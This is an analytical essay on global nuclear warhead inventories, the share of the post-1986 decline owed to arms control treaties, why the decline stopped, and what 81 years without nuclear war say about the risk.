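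Journalists have mixed the series. Axios' *How the world's inventory of nuclear weapons grew — then shrunk again* (2018) reported that the world had 85 per cent fewer warheads than at the peak and that about 15,000 were in military stockpiles. Both statements could be true only if the peak had been 100,000. The 15,000 was in fact the total inventory. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) put the mid-1980s total at more than 70,000, but The Diplomat's article about its findings, *Nuclear weapon stockpiles past and present* (2013), gave almost 64,500 as the number "in existence". The series are easy to confuse. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026), for example, excludes retired warheads from its figures for individual countries but includes them in its figure for the world.

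### The count in 2026

FAS estimates that nine countries had about 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles. About 3,912 of those were deployed, meaning on missiles or at bomber bases. About 2,100 were on high alert, ready for use at short notice.

| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
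| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| **World** | **4,012** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

The deployed figures in the table come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Their total of 4,012 is 100 more than the FAS figure of 3,912 because it includes about 100 short-range American bombs at bases in Europe. SIPRI's deployed total for 2025 was also 3,912, so comparing it with the FAS figure for 2026 shows no change, although SIPRI's estimate rose by 100.

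Further down the same page, Kristensen and colleagues give the total for 2026 as 12,321. The country figures add up to 12,187, so the larger number is probably left over from an earlier estimate. The difference is only about 1 per cent.

The world had under 9,500 usable warheads from about 2017 to 2022, but it now has more. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) puts the low point at 9,272 in 2017. *Global Nuclear Warhead Totals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also gives a low of about 9,300 that year. Since then the stockpile has grown by 473 warheads, or 5 per cent. This hardly affects the comparison with 1986, but the fall in usable warheads ended nearly a decade ago.

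Some of the recent increase reflects new information rather than new weapons. Kristensen and Korda's estimate of the world stockpile rose by 131 warheads between January 2025 and January 2026. Russia accounts for 91 of these, and Kristensen and Korda attribute that increase largely to a reassessment of its short-range forces. The other 40 are in China, India and North Korea. The longer trend is harder to attribute to reassessment, since CSIS shows China's arsenal doubling from 250 to 500 warheads between 2014 and 2024.

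### How analysts count secret weapons

Only the United States, Britain and France have ever declared the size of their stockpiles, according to SIPRI. Researchers fill the gaps by combining budget documents, treaty declarations, intelligence assessments, satellite images, private conversations with officials and occasional leaks.

Analysts estimate warhead numbers largely by counting launchers and judging how many warheads go with them. Kristensen and Korda think China has 28 mobile launchers for its DF-41 missile and that each missile carries up to three warheads, so they assign those launchers 84 warheads. They list 320 silos for another missile, the DF-31B, but assign them only 150 warheads. If they assigned one warhead to each silo, their estimate for China would rise from 620 to 790.

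A country's supply of plutonium and highly enriched uranium limits how many warheads it could have built, but governments rarely turn all of it into weapons. SIPRI warns that assuming otherwise has led people to credit Israel with 200 to 400 warheads, when leaked intelligence and the size of its forces suggest fewer than 100. North Korea may have enough material for 90 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda think it has assembled about 60.

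Official statements need checking too, because a military agency may exaggerate a rival's arsenal when it wants more money. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said Russia's stockpile was about 4,600 warheads. Kristensen and Korda think it is closer to 4,400.

Governments have occasionally released figures that show how accurate outside estimates were. In 2010 the Pentagon disclosed that the American stockpile had peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. Independent analysts had earlier estimated 32,500, which was 4 per cent too high. Outside estimates were less accurate for Britain, where new information showed that the arsenal had peaked at about 500 warheads in the 1970s, a figure Kristensen and Norris describe as significantly higher than earlier estimates.

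Moscow has made no comparable disclosure, and the Soviet Union held more than three-fifths of the world's stockpile in 1986. Brookings notes that estimates of Soviet short-range weapons are especially uncertain. The last digits of the world total, 64,449, therefore mean very little. But even if the Soviet figure was wrong by 5,000 in either direction, the fall to 2026 would be between 83.6 and 86.0 per cent, so the first premise of the optimists' argument would still hold.

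The published counts share researchers and data, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement among independent counts would be. Kristensen and Korda work on both the FAS and SIPRI estimates, FAS helps produce the Ban Monitor, and Our World in Data takes its stockpile figures from FAS. A mistake by this small group of researchers could appear in all four.

Governments are also disclosing less. The United States published its stockpile numbers from 2010 to 2018 but has done so inconsistently since. Its latest official figure, for September 2023, is 3,748. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing figures for its operational stockpile and deployed warheads. The United States and Russia stopped exchanging public data on their deployed strategic forces in 2023, and New START, which required the exchange, has since expired. In March 2026 President Macron said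 that France would enlarge its arsenal and no longer disclose its size. An error of a few hundred warheads could hide or exaggerate a rise of 473, though it makes little difference to a fall of 55,000.

### Explosive power

A warhead count includes each warhead once, regardless of its explosive yield. American submarines carry some warheads with a yield of 8 kilotons, equivalent to 8,000 tons of TNT, and others with a yield of 455 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

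The number of warheads and their combined power can move in opposite directions. Johnston (2005), in *NUCLEAR WEAPON MILESTONES (Part 2)*, estimates that the world had 44,000 warheads with a total yield of 24,000 megatons in 1972, and 67,700 with a total yield of 21,000 megatons in 1984. By these estimates, the average yield per warhead fell from about 545 kilotons to 310. Total yield had therefore probably already peaked by the time the number of warheads peaked in 1986.

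Total yield is also an imperfect measure, because a very large explosion wastes much of its energy on a small area. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the yield to the power of two-thirds. For warheads of up to one megaton, analysts therefore raise each warhead's yield in megatons to that power to get its "equivalent megatons". A one-megaton warhead counts as 1 equivalent megaton. Eight warheads of 0.125 megatons have the same combined yield, but each counts as 0.25, so together they count as 2.

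Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2025) applies this measure to the strategic warheads that missiles, submarines and bombers could carry in a single strike, whether or not that strike would disarm the enemy. In the data, which end in 2010, the total peaked at more than 15,000 equivalent megatons in the early 1980s and later fell to a little over 2,500, a reduction of about 83 per cent.

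The number of warheads fell by almost the same proportion as the megatonnage. In 2013 Kristensen and Norris put the world's stockpile at slightly more than 10,000, about 84 per cent below its peak. The stockpile count includes short-range warheads, which the megatonnage figure excludes, but there is no sign that governments cut the number of warheads while keeping most of their destructive power.

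Our World in Data's *Estimated destroyable area by nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2025) converts the same figures into land area. It assumes that each equivalent megaton destroys the unprotected buildings on 20 square miles, or 51.8 square kilometres, and compares the result with the world's 1.9 million square kilometres of urban land:

- **Early 1980s:** 15,000 × 51.8 = 777,000 square kilometres, or about 41 per cent of urban land.
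- **2010:** 2,500 × 51.8 = 129,500 square kilometres, or about 7 per cent.

The calculation assumes that every warhead would hit a city and that no two explosions would overlap, which exaggerates the destruction, but it leaves out deaths from fallout and from any cooling of the climate. The fall from 41 to 7 per cent may also overstate how much safer city dwellers became. An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible would aim at the most crowded districts first, and 2,500 equivalent megatons would be enough to hit many of them, so the warheads that governments gave up would have added less to the death toll than the ones they kept.

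### Accuracy, readiness and targets

Equivalent megatons are a poor measure of the threat to missile silos and other hardened targets, because accuracy matters more there. Analysts often use an index called counter-military potential, which divides a warhead's equivalent megatons by the square of its typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance quadruples the index, as does making the warhead eight times as powerful. The new American B61-12 bomb has a guided tail, and Kristensen and Korda explain that its greater accuracy lets it use a lower yield. A government can therefore reduce both its warheads and its megatons while getting better at destroying a rival's weapons, the ability that, in Schelling's analysis, makes a surprise attack tempting.

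The total warhead inventory has fallen since 2013, but estimates give no evidence that the number ready for quick launch has fallen too. In 2013 Kristensen and Norris estimated that about 1,800 American and Russian warheads were on missiles that could launch 5 to 15 minutes after an order. The 2026 estimate is 2,100, but it also includes some British and French warheads, so the two are not exactly comparable. Over the same period the total inventory fell from more than 17,000 to about 12,000, mostly because countries dismantled weapons that were already out of service.

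Governments can also deploy more weapons without building any. Each of America's 400 land-based missiles carries a single warhead, but half of them could carry three. Another 400 warheads for these missiles are in storage. Loading the stored warheads would double the number on land-based missiles and leave the total stockpile unchanged.

A warhead count also does not show where the weapons would land. A warhead meant for a remote silo counts the same as one meant for a capital city, and governments keep their target lists secret. Five of the nuclear states have missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Outsiders counting the launchers for these missiles cannot be sure how many have a nuclear role, and a government under attack might not know which kind of warhead was coming.

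Even the total inventory excludes dismantled warheads, but their most important parts may survive. The United States stores nearly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled weapons, about four times its number of intact warheads.

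## Why the number of warheads fell, and why the fall has stopped

Governments got rid of about 55,000 usable warheads between 1986 and 2018. The second premise of the optimists' argument is that arms control and deterrence deserve much of the credit. Deterrence explains little of the fall. A government with a secure force can manage with fewer weapons than its rival, but that was already true in the 1960s, and the big cuts came around 1990. The dates of the agreements can help test whether arms control explains the fall. If it does, most of the cuts should have come while treaties requiring them were in force.

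No treaty between Washington and Moscow has required either side to destroy a warhead. The treaties limited missiles, launchers and the warheads loaded on them. The steepest cuts in the American stockpile came when no treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons was in force.

### What each agreement limited

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced the first limits in May 1972. These limits, known as SALT I, included a five-year freeze on launchers, meaning missile silos and the tubes on submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022) records that the United States had 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 1,618. The freeze did not cover warheads, and one missile could carry several. A country could go from 500 warheads to 1,500 without adding a launcher by replacing 500 single-warhead missiles with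 three-warhead ones.

In 1972 the two countries also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each of them to two missile defence sites, and later to one. The treaty may have done more to restrain the arms race than the freeze did, because a government that expects its rival to shoot down some of its missiles has a reason to build more. But nobody can know how many warheads the superpowers would have built without it, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing for another fourteen years.

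SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, would have limited each of them to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and later to 2,250. The Arms Control Association calculates that the Soviet Union would have had to give up about 270 missiles and bombers, while the United States was below the limits and could have added some. Critics complained that the limits matched what the two sides already had. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still promised to observe it, but in May 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its decisions on the treaty. The Soviet stockpile peaked that year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The world's arsenals therefore grew throughout the SALT years and began to shrink only after Reagan had dropped the limits.

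The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty is the best example of restraint between active rivals, because Moscow agreed to give up twice as many missiles as Washington and admit American inspectors four years before the Soviet Union broke up. But each side could keep the warheads and use them on other weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* says warheads from the American cruise missiles were reportedly still awaiting dismantlement in 2021.

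The INF Treaty could account for only a small part of the global fall, even if both sides had scrapped every warhead on the missiles it banned. The main American missiles carried one warhead each, and the main Soviet one carried three. If every Soviet missile had carried three, the total would be 1,750 × 3 + 846, or about 6,100 warheads, which is 11 per cent of the global fall of 55,000. The true figure must be lower, since the Soviet total included older and shorter-range missiles that carried fewer warheads.

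The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, was the first to require deep cuts in deployed long-range forces. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Its counting rules assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and ignored some of the weapons on bombers, so a country could comply with 8,000 or 9,000 actual warheads. Each side had to eliminate surplus launchers, but it could store most of the missiles it removed and either store their warheads or load them on other missiles.

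In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made similar pledges in October, and Boris Yeltsin extended them for Russia in January 1992. These pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, included commitments to destroy some warheads, but they had no legal force and no means of verification. Even so, NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, estimates that they removed perhaps 17,000 weapons from service. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* notes that the United States still accuses Russia of not fulfilling some of its pledges.

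The next treaty, START II (1993), never took effect. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles carrying more than one warhead. Russia's parliament delayed its approval until 2000 and then attached conditions that the United States never met. In 1997 the two presidents agreed on an outline for START III, with lower limits and a plan to explore ways of making warhead cuts irreversible, but the talks produced no treaty.

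The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a single limit of 1,700 to 2,200 "strategic nuclear warheads" on each side by the end of 2012. It did not define the term, so each government could apply its own definition, and it had no verification rules of its own. New START, in force from February 2011, restored detailed rules and allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Short-range weapons and warheads in storage did not count toward these limits.

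The table lists these agreements alongside year-end figures for the American stockpile from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

| Agreement | What it limited | Did it require the destruction of warheads? | US stockpile while it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972–77) | Missile launchers | No | 26,516 → 25,542, after a rise to 28,537 in 1974 |
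| SALT II (observed 1979–86, never in force) | Launchers and heavy bombers | No | 24,138 → 23,317 |
| INF Treaty (eliminations 1987–91) | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | No, only missiles and launchers | 23,575 → 19,008 |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (first year, 1991–92) | Short-range weapons | For some types, by unverified pledge | 19,008 → 13,708 |
| START I (reductions 1994–2001) | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | No | 10,979 → 10,526 |
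| Moscow Treaty (2003–11) | Long-range warheads, as each side defined them | No | 10,027 → 5,066 (2010) |
| New START (2011–26) | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | No | 5,066 (2010) → 3,748 (2023) |

### When the warheads went

The American stockpile fell by 19,569 warheads between 1986 and 2023, and more than half of that fall happened in four years.

| Period | Fall in US stockpile | Share of the fall | Limits on long-range weapons in force |
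|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1990 | 1,925 | 10% | None |
| 1990–1994 | 10,413 | 53% | None |
| 1994–2002 | 522 | 3% | START I |
| 2002–2007 | 4,748 | 24% | START I; Moscow Treaty from 2003 |
| 2007–2023 | 1,961 | 10% | START I, then the Moscow Treaty, then New START |

START I did not enter into force until December 1994, because Russia waited for Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. By then the American stockpile had fallen by half. It shrank by only 4 per cent over the next seven years, while the two sides carried out the treaty's reductions. Many of the warheads removed from missiles in those years went into storage, where they still counted as part of the stockpile.

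This comparison slightly understates the effect of START I. American planners knew the treaty's terms from July 1991 and probably retired some long-range weapons early because they expected it to take effect. But the biggest fall in a single year, 5,300 warheads, followed Bush's announcement about short-range weapons, which START I did not cover.

A treaty can also get credit for cuts that would have happened without it. The Moscow Treaty looks like the most successful agreement of all because the American stockpile roughly halved while it was in force. But President George W. Bush had announced the cuts in deployed warheads in November 2001 and intended to make them without any treaty. He signed one because President Putin wanted a legally binding document and Secretary of State Colin Powell thought it would help Putin at home. The treaty did not constrain American plans, and it did not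 cover the stored warheads that made up much of the stockpile.

The Congressional Research Service judges that Cold War agreements "rarely forced either side to accept significant changes" in the nuclear forces it had planned. The overwhelming majority of the worldwide decline in warheads happened in the 1990s, so Kristensen and colleagues reject officials' habit of crediting it to current or recent treaties.

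The American figures are good enough to compare year by year. Moscow has never published similar figures, so any account of the Soviet and Russian reductions is less certain. Those reductions made up nearly two-thirds of the warheads that the two sides gave up between 1986 and 2026.

### What else reduced the stockpiles

The end of the Cold War best fits the timing of the reductions. Communist governments fell across eastern Europe in 1989, the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. The United States had kept thousands of nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles in Europe to stop a Soviet invasion that was no longer possible. Soviet leaders worried that new governments or thieves might get the weapons spread across fifteen republics. Both sides therefore had good reasons, independent of any negotiations, to withdraw short-range weapons quickly.

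But the effects of the thaw and the agreements are hard to separate. The INF talks collapsed in 1983 and succeeded only after Gorbachev came to power, so a change in Soviet politics made the treaty possible. The treaty may then have helped end the rivalry by showing each government that the other would keep a bargain. Nobody can measure that effect, but it would be unreasonable to assume it was zero.

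Cost mattered most in Russia. Many of Russia's warheads were on the multiple-warhead missiles that START II would have banned, and keeping as many warheads as the treaty allowed would have meant building hundreds of new single-warhead missiles. Russian politicians therefore asked for a lower limit, which would bring the United States down closer to the level Russia was likely to reach by the end of the 1990s anyway because of its budget. Dismantling weapons costs money too, and the United States has spent more than $1 billion a year on programmes to secure and eliminate weapons in the former Soviet Union.

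The United States also bought uranium from Russian weapons. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and sold it as fuel for American power stations. Deliveries under the programme, nicknamed Megatons to Megawatts, ran from 1995 to 2013 and supplied about a tenth of American electricity for much of that time. Its supporters say it eliminated 20,000 warheads, a figure that assumes 25 kilograms of uranium in each. The programme gave Russia a reason to dismantle weapons and made them harder to rebuild. But Russia had generally retired those weapons already, and the number of warheads began to fall before deliveries started, so the programme cannot explain the first years of the fall.

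None of these causes explains why the American stockpile shrank by 29 per cent, from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 22,217 in 1989. No treaty required the reduction, and for most of the period the rivalry showed no sign of ending. The Soviet Union kept adding warheads until 1986. The most likely explanation is that the United States was retiring old bombs, air-defence weapons and battlefield weapons faster than it was adding warheads to its new missiles.

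More accurate missiles may have helped, because each target then needs fewer warheads. There is some direct evidence from the 2010s, when a Pentagon official told Congress that the B61-12 would let the United States cut its stock of nuclear bombs by nearly half. But accuracy can't be the main cause of the global fall, because it improved gradually while the stockpile dropped suddenly. When Soviet missiles became more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s, Moscow used them to threaten more targets instead of reducing its arsenal.

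### How much arms control can claim

Defenders of arms control can concede that governments wanted to cut their arsenals for other reasons and still reasonably argue that treaties made the cuts predictable, verifiable and hard to reverse. Without a treaty, a government that reduces its forces has to worry that its rival will stop its own cuts halfway.

Russia's behaviour in 2001 supports the point about predictability. Bush offered to cut American forces without asking for anything in return, but Putin still wanted a binding agreement, because without one an American president could reverse the cuts at will. Treaties also gave each side reliable information. By early 2020 the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 19,700 notifications about their forces under New START, in addition to carrying out inspections. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that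 even after Russia suspended its participation, Washington could still judge "with high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024.

Treaties made cuts to delivery systems hard to reverse, since a country cannot quickly replace a destroyed silo or a scrapped class of missiles. They did much less to make warhead cuts permanent. George W. Bush's administration rejected proposals to make warhead cuts irreversible because it wanted to be able to put stored warheads back on missiles. The United States has dismantled 12,088 warheads since 1994, which is harder to reverse than storing them, but no treaty required it.

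Unilateral cuts can be even easier to reverse. Britain planned to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 the government raised the ceiling to 260 without breaking any agreement or having to consult anyone.

START I's best achievement was helping to prevent three more nuclear states, which hardly shows in the global warhead count. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 30 per cent of the long-range weapons the treaty covered were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Those governments could not launch them, but they might eventually have taken control. Instead, they joined START I and agreed to give the weapons up, and Ukraine received compensation and security assurances in return. Kazakhstan sent Russia the warheads from 104 of the heaviest Soviet missiles, which left the world total unchanged.

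By a rough calculation, arms control accounts for between about 13 and 40 per cent of the fall in US warheads since 1986. The lower figure comes from crediting binding treaties with all the warheads on the 846 missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty, the fall of 453 while the two sides carried out START I, and the fall of 1,318 between 2010 and 2023, nearly all of it under New START. Together these come to about 2,600 warheads. The higher figure also includes the 5,300 warheads that left the stockpile in the year after Bush's 1991 initiative.

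Both figures could be too high or too low. The lower one leaves out weapons that the United States retired early because it expected START I to take effect, but it includes cuts under New START that the armed forces might have made anyway. In September 2019 the United States had 1,376 deployed warheads under the treaty's rules, 174 below the limit of 1,550, so the limit was not the only reason the number was low.

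The higher figure depends on what counts as arms control. Schelling's definition includes reciprocated restraint without a treaty, and the 1991 initiatives are the most impressive case of it on record. The 17,000 weapons the two superpowers withdrew would be nearly a third of the global fall. But Bush made his offer as the Soviet Union was breaking up. The initiatives show how quickly two governments can disarm when they have largely stopped being enemies, and are weaker evidence of what enemies will do.

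Arms control therefore directly caused a minority of the fall and helped make the rest safer and more orderly. The second premise is true if "did much to cause" means this, but false if it means that treaties made governments give up most of their warheads.

### Why the fall stopped

The world's usable stockpile reached its lowest point in 2017, nearly nine years before New START expired, so the treaty's end cannot have started the rise. The growth came from countries and weapons that the treaty did not cover.

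China's buildup is the biggest single reason the fall has stopped. Its arsenal has more than doubled since 2014, to about 620 warheads, and in 2022 the US Department of Defense predicted that it would have about 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues caution that this prediction depends on uncertain assumptions about new silos, the number of warheads on each missile and the supply of bomb material. China has never accepted a limit on its warheads. It says the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first because their arsenals are far larger. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Britain also appear to be adding warheads, and none has ever joined a treaty limiting its stockpile.

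Meanwhile, the United States and Russia, which produced the fall, have nearly run out of easy cuts. The United States dismantled 1,369 warheads in the 1994 fiscal year and 69 in 2023. Russia probably dismantles between 50 and 200 a year. SIPRI expects new warheads worldwide to outnumber dismantled ones soon, and then the total inventory will start to rise too.

The treaties between Washington and Moscow broke down over the same period, although the trouble began earlier. In 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty to build defences against countries such as North Korea, and Russia responded by abandoning START II. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then denied testing it at the banned range. It also accused the United States of putting launchers in Romania that could fire similar missiles.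 The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 and, a year later, from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

That left New START, which Presidents Biden and Putin extended for five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it ended if the United States did the same. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Washington did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Trump administration wanted a new agreement that would include China.

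The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, had no binding cap on long-range offensive weapons for seventeen years after the SALT I freeze expired in 1977. SALT II never took effect, and START I did not enter into force until 1994, though the two countries observed informal limits until 1986. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes the present as the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped strategic nuclear weapons. The arsenals grew during the first half of that earlier gap and shrank rapidly during the second, so the absence of a treaty does not by itself determine what governments will do.

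Relations between the two governments are a better guide, and they are currently poor. Both countries could load stored warheads onto existing missiles. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told a Senate committee in February that Russia could sprint ahead if the United States began a race to do so. The latest worldwide counts are from the beginning of 2026, so they do not show whether either country has since started loading more warheads.

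### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. It was the first summit of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. Their joint declaration repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

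The three presidents set no date for the dialogue and announced no negotiations on limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin acknowledged the declaration did not set ambitious goals and was not binding. The rest of the declaration dealt with reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

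Trump told Fox News that day that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese ask whether he will cut his own arsenal by 2,000. A cut that size would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times as many as China has now. Trump also said that a country needs only about ten warheads, but that deep cuts would be hard for him.

China showed one faint sign of movement. In remarks its government released before the meeting, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, which is standard Chinese policy. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that he did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate. The omission is not a concession, and China may restore the condition at the first meeting.

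In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the summit a missed opportunity. The same three countries, together with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in January 2022, when they also endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month. The five have held occasional talks about nuclear policy since 2010, most recently in October 2026, but have not agreed on any limits. Kimball would like them to freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

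Kimball is right that the declaration commits nobody to anything. It may still be useful if the dialogue takes place, because American and Chinese officials have not held formal arms control talks since November 2023. China declined to continue those talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes quieter contacts this year, partly about an American allegation that China carried out a small nuclear test in 2020. SALT also began with talks, but they took two and a half years to produce even a freeze on launchers, and another fifteen years passed before a treaty eliminated any missiles.

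### How long the agreements lasted

None of the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear forces is still in force. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, the INF Treaty a little longer, START I and New START fifteen years each, and the Moscow Treaty less than eight. That is a respectable record for agreements between hostile governments, and most of the treaties stayed in force after the leaders who signed them had left office.

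The two longest-lived treaties were also the two that banned something outright, and each ended after one government decided that a banned weapon was worth more to it than the agreement. The United States came to want the missile defences prohibited by the ABM Treaty, and Russia apparently came to want a cruise missile prohibited by the INF Treaty. New START ended partly because of the war in Ukraine and partly because of the growth of China's arsenal, which nobody had thought large enough to include in 2010.

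The draft treaty on superintelligence that MIRI's researchers published in 2025 would need to hold, perhaps for decades, even though its members would have strong reasons from the first day to want the technology it restricts. The nuclear treaties that lasted about thirty years prohibited weapons that their members could do without for most of that time. They also left each side with thousands of warheads in case the other cheated.

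## Whether the risk of nuclear war fell with the arsenals

The third premise of the optimists' argument is that the danger from nuclear weapons fell along with the number of warheads. That danger depends on the chance of a nuclear war each year and on the damage it would do. The cuts almost certainly reduced the most damage a war could do, though one might still kill billions of people. It is much harder to tell whether the cuts made war less likely, because nobody can measure a change in the frequency of something that has not happened since 1945.

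### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

If the chance that some state uses a nuclear weapon in war is *p* every year, then the chance of a year without such use is 1 − *p*, and the chance of 81 such years in a row is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
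| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if it gave the observed result less than a 5 per cent chance. By that standard, the record rules out a constant yearly risk only if it is above about 3.6 per cent. A risk of 1 per cent a year is well below that threshold but would still make war more likely than not within a century.

The years without a nuclear war are still some evidence that the risk is low. Someone who first thought risks of 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely should now give the higher figure about a one-in-three chance.

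The third premise, however, is about whether the risk changed. The world's arsenals grew for about 41 years after 1945, and all the big cuts came in the 40 years since. Neither period had a nuclear war. If the yearly risk was 2 per cent during the growth and 0.2 per cent afterwards, the chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout both periods was about 40 per cent. If the risk instead rose from 0.2 to 2 per cent, the chance was about 41 per cent. The absence of war therefore fits a tenfold fall in risk and a tenfold rise almost equally well.

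Survivorship bias is also a problem, because only people who are still alive can count the quiet years. Of 1,000 worlds like this one, each with a 1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war, about 443 would have had no nuclear war after 81 years and 557 would have had at least one. If every war killed everyone, all the people left to study history would find a peaceful record, whether the yearly risk was 1 per cent or 5 per cent, so they could not use that record to estimate the risk.

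If a nuclear war would kill only some people, the peaceful record loses some of its value as evidence, but not all. If each world that had a war lost half its people, about 61 per cent of the people left alive across all the worlds would live in one that had had no nuclear war. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the figure would be 96 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether to count observers in this way. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for philanthropists, thinks the objection is fairly weak because many nuclear wars would leave plenty of survivors. A war with one or two nuclear explosions would have left nearly everyone alive to record it, so the absence of small nuclear wars is real evidence.

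### Near misses

The calculation above assumes the same risk every year, but much of the risk may have come from a few days of crisis. Soon after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy told an adviser that he had put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. Twenty-six years later, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at no more than 1 in 100. Scouras finds these estimates more compelling than most because both men had managed the crisis, but the estimates differ by a factor of at least thirty. A one-in-three chance of war in that crisis alone would equal the total risk over 81 years at 0.5 per cent a year.

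Neither man knew at the time how close a Soviet submarine had come to firing a nuclear torpedo. American ships were dropping non-lethal depth charges to force it to the surface. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had lost radio contact, thought war might already have begun, and wanted to fire. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, happened to be on board and refused to agree.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a false alarm and did not report them as an attack. That November, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, which many accounts say nearly provoked a Soviet strike. Ruhl says recent historical research makes the episode look much less dangerous.

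On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a scientific rocket, launched to study the aurora over Svalbard, for an American Trident missile. The alarm went up to President Yeltsin, who decided not to retaliate. Russia had received notice of the launch, but according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the notice had not reached the people who ran its nuclear forces.

The pessimistic reading is that the world was lucky. If someone else had been on duty in 1983, or if Arkhipov had sailed on a different submarine, there might have been a nuclear war. The optimistic reading is that safeguards worked. The submarine captain needed other officers' consent, Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide what to do with his report, and Yeltsin waited. The submarine incident supports both readings, since the need for consent was a safeguard but Arkhipov's presence was luck.

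The number of near misses matters less than how close each one came to war. If there were ten, and each had a 5 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance that at least one would do so was about 40 per cent. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance, the combined chance was about 5 per cent. Historians cannot rerun the incidents to learn which figure is closer. Accounts of some famous cases may be exaggerated, and other incidents may still be secret.

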